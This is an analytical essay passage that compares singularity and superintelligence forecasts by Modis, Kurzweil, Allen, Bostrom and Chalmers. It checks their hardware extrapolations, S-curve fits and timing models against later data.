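An exponential has no real knee, so Modis looks for the point where an S-curve visibly departs from the exponential it resembled:

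1. The S-curve is X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t0))), where M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, it almost equals the exponential M·e^(a(t − t0)).
2. Let u stand for e^(a(t − t0)). The exponential is then at Mu and the S-curve at Mu/(1 + u), so the exponential is higher by a fraction u of the S-curve's value.
3. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15%. Setting u = 0.15 puts the S-curve at 0.15/1.15, or 13%, of its ceiling. The ceiling is then 7.7 times the current level, which he rounds to 7.

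This gives the latest point at which a trend could still look exponential. Modis uses a rule of thumb from biology to estimate the earliest point at which a trend could matter to society. A tree below 10% of its final height is a seedling that a rabbit can eat, and he thinks any process below 10% of its potential is similarly unable to have a serious impact. Modis gives a shorter version of the argument in *There Will Be No Singularity*, where he concludes that a trend now approaching its knee can grow by only another factor of 7 to 10.

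The algebra is correct, but the upper limit depends entirely on the seedling analogy. If data still fit an exponential, the process is below 13% of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold rise left. Computing is a counterexample to the 10% rule. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. The 2005 level was therefore less than 0.01% of the eventual ceiling, yet computers had plainly changed society by then.

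In a comment accompanying Modis's chapter, Vinge asks how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A limit on progress prevents a singularity only if it is below that requirement. Kurzweil's 2024 figure, worked back at one doubling every 18 months, implies that $1,000 bought about 2 × 10¹² calculations per second in 2012. After a sevenfold rise from there, the computing power of one brain, by Kurzweil's 2001 estimate, would cost about $1.5 million. Modis's limit would therefore have ruled out the billionfold multiple behind Kurzweil's 2045 date, but a company could still have afforded a computer as powerful as a brain.

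### Does a chain of S-curves level off too?

Kurzweil agrees that each computing technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new one to take over each time. Modis replies that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve, which he calls an envelope. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Each series traced one large S-curve. In his model, successive bursts grow larger and longer until the midpoint of the envelope, then become smaller and shorter. He can therefore estimate a technology's remaining potential from how quickly new products replace old ones. If a computer maker's product names change three times as often as they used to, his method implies that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

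Both of Modis's historical examples have an obvious limit, since the number of stable elements is finite and so is the land in Italy where track can be laid. The limit for computing is harder to estimate, and his population curves show how hard it is to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. The curve he fits to data for 1900–2009 levels off below 10 billion people, while the one he fits to the years 0–2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

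The method also failed for Windows. Modis put the midpoint of the Windows envelope at XP, which Microsoft replaced after a little over five years. He expected ever shorter gaps between versions until the late 2020s, but Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor.

Kurzweil replied, also alongside the chapter, that Modis had measured the wrong things. He argued that the law of accelerating returns concerns the price and capacity of information technology, so US GDP, car accidents and AIDS cases have no bearing on it. Transistors per chip belong to a single paradigm, and the number of internet users will stop growing once everyone is online. He considered calculations per second per dollar the right measure, and it had not slowed. He accepted that physics sets a final limit, but thought computing could still improve by a factor of trillions. Even a trillionfold improvement takes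 forty doublings, which at one every 18 months would last from 2012 to about 2072.

Kurzweil was right that the trend had not slowed, but his later figures do not support his claim that it was speeding up. In his reply, he defines the law more narrowly than in 2001, when he applied it to technology in general and to biological evolution.

One of Modis's own examples supports Kurzweil's point that a new method can renew growth. Modis fitted an S-curve to cumulative US oil production, and the curve was flattening by 2012. Fracking then opened up new deposits. According to the US Energy Information Administration, US output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to about 13 million in 2024, well above the 1970 peak of 9.6 million. A new computing method may not arrive every time an old one slows, but a flattening curve does not rule one out.

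### Lists of historical milestones

Both men also use lists of turning points in history. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) drew on thirteen lists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis grouped their 302 dates, from the Big Bang to the internet, into 28 milestones. Kurzweil graphed the same data early in his 2005 book as evidence of acceleration.

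Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each brings is inversely proportional to that interval. He then fits an exponential and an S-curve to the change per milestone. On the exponential, each interval is slightly less than half as long as the one before. The intervals shrink like the doubling times in a speed explosion, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by the early 2020s. On the S-curve, change is fastest around 1990 and the intervals soon begin to lengthen. The S-curve fits only somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential.

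Modis returned to the question with twenty more years of data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. The exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The S-curve put the next one around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. The missing milestones are evidence against a runaway exponential in his data, but not against 2029 or 2045, because Kurzweil based those dates on computing power.

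Modis (2025) then changed his count of milestones in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted and fifteen years later than the exponential predicted. After refitting the S-curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire, he expects the next one in 2050–2052. The peak of change has also moved, from about 1990 to about 2016 if one interpolates between his dates for the internet and AI. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) expects the milestone around 2050 to combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and to bring less change than AI.

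These results depend on a few dates. Modis says everything before the Renaissance fits a plain exponential, so the evidence for a peak comes from the five intervals since then: 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The two equal intervals are the main sign of a slowdown. Modis dates AI to when society began to feel its effects. Dating it instead to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, would put it four years from the exponential's prediction and 21 from the S-curve's.

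Modis himself raises a more basic objection in his 2012 chapter, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He allows that fading memory alone might produce the whole exponential pattern, and a simple calculation shows that this is plausible. If someone picked 28 events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 15.5 billion years ago and 5 years ago, each interval would be 2.2 times shorter than the last, compared with 2.1 times in Modis's fitted exponential. A list biased toward recent events in this way would appear to approach a singularity in whatever century someone compiled it. Modis also sorted the events into time bins that widen toward the past and chose the widths so that each bin held one cluster, which builds in some of the regularity.

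The choice of events is also subjective. Modis added his own list in 2002, partly because the others neglected the twentieth century, the period needed to tell the two curves apart. For the 2025 paper, he emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested additions, and used 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He now describes the method as approximate and heuristic.

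Another critic puts the peak much earlier. According to *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post that mocks both sides, the physicist Jonathan Huebner calculated that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Huebner counted innovations per person, which is a poor guide to the total pace of change. The world has about six times as many people as in 1873, so innovation per person could have fallen by five-sixths without any drop in the total.

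### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Modis: internet use outside the US and EU levels off at 33% | About 70% in 2025 |
| Modis: internet use levels off at 72% in the US and not much above 67% in the EU | Above 90% in both |
| Modis: US economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | 2.4% a year in 2012–2024, up from 1.8% in 2000–2012 |
| Modis: transistors per processor rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level | More than thirtyfold by 2024 |
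| Modis: AIDS levels off at 2.3% of US deaths (from data up to 1988) | Close to that level by 1995, then a decline as treatment improved |
| Kurzweil: Moore's law ends by 2019 | Slower, but still continuing in 2024 |
| Kurzweil: the doubling time of computing per dollar keeps shrinking | Roughly constant |

The internet figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that counts users, which estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025. Even if that included every resident of the US and the EU, about 5.2 billion of the 7.4 billion people elsewhere would be online. Modis had written that use in Africa, China and India would grow by a large factor, but only after about a decade of slow growth. That slow decade did not occur, and the number of users rose from roughly 1 billion in 2005 to 3 billion in 2015 and 6 billion in 2025.

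Figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis support half of what Modis said about the economy. Growth averaged about 3.5% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so he was right that a single exponential fits badly. But he also thought GDP had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve, after which each year should add fewer dollars than the last. In 2017 prices, the economy grew by about $0.4 trillion in 2013 and by more than $0.6 trillion in 2024.

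The transistor comparison is rougher because one of the chips is specialized for AI. Intel's Poulson processor, which Modis used as his 2012 data point, had 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's 2024 AI chip, Blackwell, joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Taken at face value, the counts per piece of silicon imply a doubling every 2.4 years, slower than the traditional two years.

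Modis's method worked for AIDS, which was spreading through a limited group of people, but worked badly where cheaper or better technology kept raising the limit. Computing has so far grown exponentially at a steady rate, without the ceiling Modis expected or the acceleration Kurzweil saw in 2001.

### The complexity brake

The second line of criticism would apply even if hardware kept improving forever. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that building the software for a singularity requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which gets harder to reach as science advances. The further researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they contrasted the brain with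 a computer, saying that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not on anything like Kurzweil's schedule.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the argument into three possible routes to the software, and Allen considered each unlikely to succeed by 2045. Researchers could come to understand the brain, but scientific insights arrive irregularly. They could copy a brain from scans, but they would still have to know how its parts behave. Or they could build something equivalent from scratch, but AI research seemed far from that goal and subject to the same brake. AI Impacts objects that Allen measured neither the distance to the goal nor the speed of progress, so even slow progress toward a distant goal could reach it before 2045.

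In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. On the brain, he mainly argued that the genome is far too small to specify each structure separately, so a limited number of designs must repeat many times.

In his reply to Modis the next year, Kurzweil also argued that software can improve quickly, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This is strong evidence of fast improvement on precisely defined problems, where everyone can tell whether a new method is better. In 2011 there was no comparable way to measure progress toward understanding cognition.

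### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

In 2010 Kurzweil put the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and equated that half with a million lines of code. In a Gizmodo article, the biologist PZ Myers called the premise that the genome contains the brain's design "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells should use them, and that the brain emerges as cells interact during development, in ways that biologists barely understand.

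Kurzweil had already accepted much of this. In his earlier Edge essay, *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he wrote that the genome specifies processes that combine randomness with self-organization, and estimated that a record of the brain's connections alone would contain a million times as much information as the genome. The two men therefore agree that development supplies most of the detail, but disagree about whether the genome's small size makes the brain manageable for engineers.

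Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, helps separate the two claims. The genome limits the complexity of a newborn's brain if the chemistry of the cell and the womb is taken as given. An embryo already has that chemistry, whereas an engineer has to simulate it or find a shortcut. The limit also excludes whatever the brain later learns. Kurzweil was right that the initial design contains a modest amount of information, but Myers was right that nobody can simply read that design directly from the genome. Similarly, in medicine, Scientific American cited reports that patients had seen little of the promised benefit a decade after the first draft of the human genome.

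### What language models add

Engineers build a language model by writing a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. They then train it further on feedback and on problems with checkable answers. The resulting models hold conversations, write software and prove new theorems, although nobody mapped a brain to build them or has a deep theory of how they do it. This contradicts the central premise of the complexity brake. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that a singularity does not require understanding, though he was thinking of scanning.

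Kurzweil did not expect this route to be the main one either. In his 2012 reply to Modis, he still described exponential progress in reverse-engineering the brain as his primary thesis.

Language models also support part of each side's case about the genome. A short training program and a huge amount of text can produce a network far more complex than the program, much as Kurzweil thought a genome and experience produce a mind. But researchers can read every parameter of such a network and still not be able to explain most of what it does, which is close to Myers's point about the genome. Complexity may make these systems harder to understand without preventing people from building them.

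The complexity brake is therefore a weak argument against Kurzweil's 2029 date, since AI can reach human level without a theory of cognition. It is a stronger argument against the 2045 singularity as he now defines it, because connecting living brains to computers in the cloud requires detailed knowledge of how neurons represent thoughts, the kind of science Allen and Greaves expected to be slow.

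## How did Bostrom estimate the time to superintelligence?

Like Kurzweil, Bostrom estimated the processing power of the human brain and asked when computers would match it. His 1998 essay gave ranges instead of single years and considered the world's fastest computer instead of what $1,000 buys. He set out the case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. Supercomputers later reached both of his hardware thresholds within the years he gave, but human-level AI did not arrive at the same time.

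### Two estimates of the brain

Bostrom got his upper estimate by counting every signal. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons communicate. He assumed that each synapse carries 100 signals a second and that each signal contains about 5 bits. Multiplying these figures gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Bostrom thought the computing power needed to match the brain could not be much higher than his estimate but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a computer might get the same result with far less work.

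The lower estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started with the retina because robot vision programs could already imitate how it detects edges in an image. He scaled up the computing power such a program needs from the retina to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina was less efficient than the rest of the brain. If anything, he expected evolution to have optimized a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought.

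Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, was less confident in this method. She noted that Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by weight, which may be a poor guide to computation, and that the retina may do more than the programs that imitate it.

Bostrom acknowledged another weakness in the lower estimate. To run a brain on 10¹⁴ operations per second, programmers must know how to replace a group of 1,000 neurons with something much simpler. If they can learn this only by first building a whole artificial brain, the reduction in computation comes too late to affect the date of human-level AI.

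### From operations to years

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom gave the standard doubling time for processor speed as 18 months, but recent data suggested 12 months, so he calculated with both.

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
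| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015–2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.3 | spring 2015 | around the start of 2024 | 2015–2024 |

His later range matches the unrounded figure. The thousandfold gap between the two brain estimates is only ten doublings, so it shifts the date by 10 to 15 years.

These dates were for the world's best machines, which AI researchers could not normally use, so Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get equivalent hardware. Ten years after 2024 is 2034, close to the end of his "first third".

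Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only about fifteen years, until 2012. He expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit around 2007, but manufacturers were already working on replacements, including extreme ultraviolet light for etching finer circuits and chips with more layers. Beyond 2012, he thought forecasters would have to rely on what is physically possible, which doesn't show when anyone will build it. Rising costs could also slow progress. A new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and the growth in funding had to level off eventually.

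His entire 2015–2024 range therefore falls after the period in which he thought Moore's law had much predictive power. He saw no particular reason for Moore's law to stop holding in 2012, but the range only describes what would happen if the trend continued.

### The software half

Bostrom doubted that people could build a mind by typing in facts and rules by hand, as the CYC project had tried to do for more than a decade. He preferred a machine that learns as a child does, which would need sensory input, a suitable initial structure and the right learning rules. Cameras and microphones could supply the input. The initial structure was the harder problem, because copying the brain might take far too long if every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring.

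Bostrom inferred that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device, perhaps with only two or three learning rules. One reason was that the cortex is adaptable, or plastic. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. The cortex also looks much the same from region to region and across species.

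An obvious objection is that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people but no human-level language. Bostrom replied that a small difference could explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He also acknowledged that plasticity has limits. People who lose the hippocampus, a more primitive part of the brain, can no longer learn new facts, because no other region takes over its role.

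Like Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome, this does not show how long the research will take. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, which gave 2012, for learning the brain's basic principles well enough to use them in a computer. This would not require understanding the brain completely. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years earlier. His date for human-level AI depends on the fifteen-year guess as much as on the hardware calculation.

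He also had to explain why AI had disappointed people before. Moravec had observed that AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million operations per second for decades, because budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. A million operations per second is a hundred million times less than even the lower estimate of the brain's computing power. That gap explains why early AI could not have succeeded, but does not show that hardware was the only obstacle.

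Bostrom expected the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to be short. Faster chips alone would make the AI think faster, and one machine could copy skills that another had learned. In 1998 he did not estimate how many years this step would take, and he modeled the takeoff only later.

### How the estimates fared

Bostrom added four postscripts to the essay. In the one from October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. The speed record had doubled about every 13 months since 1997, close to his faster assumption. But he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

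In the same postscript, Bostrom widened the range of estimates for the brain's computing power. Work on imitating the early stages of hearing had also pointed to 10¹⁴ operations per second. But Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, planned to simulate neurons in much greater biological detail, and Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. With his own count of 10¹¹ neurons, the figure would be ten times higher. Going from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁹ takes nearly 18 doublings, or about 26 years at 18 months each.

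Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in June 2018, when the American machine Summit reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ on the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by their speed on a standard mathematical problem. China's Sunway TaihuLight had come close in 2016 with 9.3 × 10¹⁶, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Between 1997 and 2018 the record doubled about every 15 months, midway between Bostrom's two assumed doubling times. The comparison is approximate because the list counts arithmetic on long decimal numbers, while Bostrom's "operations" are less precisely defined.

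Bostrom was less successful at predicting the software. Most neural networks of the 1990s learned through backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. He thought backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training times rose steeply with size. It also needed someone to supply the correct output for every example, which he thought would be possible only for specialized tasks. He hoped neuroscience would provide better learning rules.

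Backpropagation, which Bostrom had dismissed, became the standard way to train modern AI. The network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 650,000 artificial neurons, and its developers trained it with backpropagation in under a week on two graphics cards. Language models need far fewer human-supplied answers, because the text they learn to predict already contains the answers. Bostrom was right to favor general learning over hand-coded knowledge, and roughly right that a few simple rules could accomplish a lot. But engineers found that backpropagation worked once they had enough data and computing power, so his estimate for neuroscience mattered little.

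In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had outlined "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without denying that someone could outline a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50%, so it is a mistake to cite 2033 as his prediction.

### What a hardware extrapolation can show

Grace found that about half of the published AI timeline analyses her group could locate relied on extrapolating hardware, as Kurzweil and Bostrom did. She considered this a reasonable start but thought it probably produced wildly inaccurate dates.

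Her main objection was that hardware and software can substitute for each other. Her example was two programs that play the board game Go by simulating possible continuations. MoGo needed 64 simulations to play as well as FatMan did with 1,024. Each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing, so the real saving was smaller than sixteenfold. If general intelligence works similarly, good programmers could reach human level with much less processing power than the brain has, and poor ones might need much more. Computers matched people at chess long before they matched the brain's estimated processing power.

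Grace still thought brain-equivalent hardware was relevant. If human engineers are equally likely to be better or worse than evolution at designing minds, the brain is a sensible middle estimate of the hardware required. It is also a better guide if large improvements in software save only a little hardware, because AI would then arrive at around the same time for a wide range of software quality. She knew of no strong evidence for this, and concluded that the chance of human-level AI was only moderately higher around the time hardware matched the brain.

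The estimate also depends on the price threshold. Grace pointed out that a company would willingly pay $1 million to build human-level AI, so waiting until it costs $1,000 delays the estimate by about fifteen years. Bostrom avoided most of this problem by using supercomputers, and in 2000 he suggested tracking how much computing $100 million buys. That budget is 100,000 times Kurzweil's $1,000, so it buys the same computing about 25 years earlier if prices halve every 18 months.

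All of these figures are for a computer that can run a brain, and teaching one quickly would take more computing power. A person needs about twenty years to grow up, and so would an artificial brain that learned at the same speed. To fit those twenty years into three months, its developers would need 80 times as much computing power, which would take another six to ten years of doublings to reach. They would also have to allow for failed attempts.

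A hardware extrapolation can therefore show that AI was very unlikely to succeed when computers were millions of times too weak. It can also show when a lack of computing power stops being a good explanation for failure. It cannot show how long the remaining work will take, and it gives no further date once computers have passed the threshold. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so together they reach about 10²⁰, above even Bostrom's figure for a Blue Brain simulation.

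### What Bostrom has said since

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied less on hardware and more on expert opinion, including a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller. He concluded that human-level AI had a fairly good chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He thought the surveyed experts were too confident that it would arrive by 2075.

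The book also contains a very different hardware estimate, for the case where programmers cannot design intelligence or copy it from the brain and have to rediscover it by simulating evolution. Bostrom calculated that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and that another century of Moore's law would not be enough. The hardware requirement thus depends greatly on how much of the design people can find by other means.

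His more recent comments suggest that he now expects superintelligence sooner. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as saying that the world seems to be "on the track towards" AGI and that the speed of recent developments has impressed him. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he called superintelligence near enough to concern people alive today. According to Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of his July 2026 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, he thought it could arrive within a few years. These remarks are less precise than his 2008 statement, which gave a year and a limit on the probability.

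Bostrom also told Gulan Media he was surprised that AI systems had remained roughly human-level, and able to hold a conversation, for at least several years without becoming superintelligent. In 1998 he had expected the step to superintelligence to be short.

### When should superintelligence arrive?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) discusses when superintelligence should come and does not try to predict when it will arrive. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where waiting may make the operation safer but patients die in the meantime.

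In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch cures aging and raises this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life as long as the chance of failure is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. This limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit, and would fall to 33% if success left people only 60 years to live.

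The model becomes more informative when safety research can reduce the risk over time. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the continuous rate at which research reduces that chance. The best time to wait, t*, is then

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

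If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The formula is equivalent to launching when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by waiting. The table combines this threshold with some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
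|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is best if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. Valuing future years less can change the best wait considerably. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, a 3% yearly discount raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. The best wait falls back to zero if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today.

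Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If people could also speed up AGI development, it would be best to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

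The five years in this scenario are an assumption. Bostrom also runs the model with AGI available now, in ten years, or in twenty years, without saying which is most likely.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers learn more by testing it. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some others, it shortens the pause because good results justify going ahead sooner.

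Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could move AI development to less careful countries. Hardware could also keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden jump in AI abilities when it ends. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

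Much of the disagreement depends on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and he told Gulan Media that giving them equal weight might favor more patience. A small change to his model shows how much longer the wait could be. Suppose the goal is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them. If research reduces the AI risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 0.9%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, this means waiting 29 years instead of eight months.

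## What does Chalmers's argument say about timing?

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers asked what would have to be true for superintelligence to arrive at all, and he gave each step a loose time limit. His argument sets out an order of events with a deadline measured in centuries. He did not calculate when computers would match the brain. He also gave personal estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, but these do not follow from the argument.

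Chalmers argues in three steps, using his levels of AI (at least average human intelligence), AI+ (beyond any human) and AI++ (superintelligence):

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will exist "before too long". Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war might stop them, or they might decide not to create such systems.

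Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" means within the sum of the three periods, plus a century or so. He thought "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but chose decades to be conservative. If "centuries" means 300 years and "decades" means 50, the three periods total 400 years, which counted from 2010 end in 2410. Most of that time is for reaching human-level AI. The periods are upper limits, so the argument is compatible with all three steps happening within a few years.

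### Reaching human level

Chalmers expects human-level AI partly because the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws. People should eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behavior. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computer program could do everything the brain does, but Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer program. The philosopher John Searle has argued that even a faithful simulation might not have a mind. Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior alone, so his argument does not require the machine to have one.

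His other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman found a weakness in this argument. Intelligence might evolve on almost no planets, yet any beings who wonder about it will live on a planet where it did. We may therefore learn little from its appearance on Earth about how hard it is to produce. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

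The reply also gives a rough schedule for brain emulation. By the end of this century, Chalmers thought, researchers would very likely be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change. A second century should be enough for any remaining details of neurons and the brain's overall organization, and a third for the body and its surroundings. That puts full emulation at around 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and meant them to be conservative.

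Such a slow schedule protects the argument from most objections about timing. When the engineer Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI was far from human level, Chalmers answered that this might cast doubt on predictions of years or perhaps decades, but hardly on a prediction of centuries. He was right, but his deadline is so loose that nothing observed in the next hundred years could show it to be wrong.

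### From human level to AI+

To get from AI to AI+, people need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving them does not make them more intelligent. Emulation is similarly limited because, beyond some point, a better emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same brain. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are more promising, since engineers can usually improve them.

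Brain emulation, the method that best supports the first step, is therefore poorly suited to the second. Chalmers answers that emulated brains could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and so help people find an extendible method. This is plausible, but no one knows how long that research would take, and Chalmers expects the whole second step to take decades at most.

The difficulty matters less now that AI has advanced through machine learning, which Chalmers had listed among the extendible methods. Developers can improve the learning algorithm or train a system for longer. A model that only imitates human writing might still stall near its writers' level. But developers now also reward models for better answers in mathematics and coding, as Chalmers pointed out in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (2026), an interview on the journalist Chris Hayes's podcast Why Is This Happening?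 Such training can reward a correct answer that no person has found.

### The proportionality thesis

To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers uses Good's argument that smarter machines design even smarter machines. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

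If people can build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, then according to the thesis, that system can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, reaching it takes 49 generations. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

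Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in intelligence between people can lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he designed a computer, while most people design nothing of importance. This example is weak support because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers, and his computer was not an intelligent system that could design a more intelligent successor.

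A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parallel that shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. A "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thought this would probably fail because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. A feedback loop is therefore not enough for an explosion. In 2012 he said that the success of his argument might depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentaries had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged it in detail.

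Even if the thesis is true, it does not determine how long a generation takes. If each generation takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which is longer than "within decades" usually suggests, but if each takes six months, they take about 25 years. Chalmers gets the shorter time by assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

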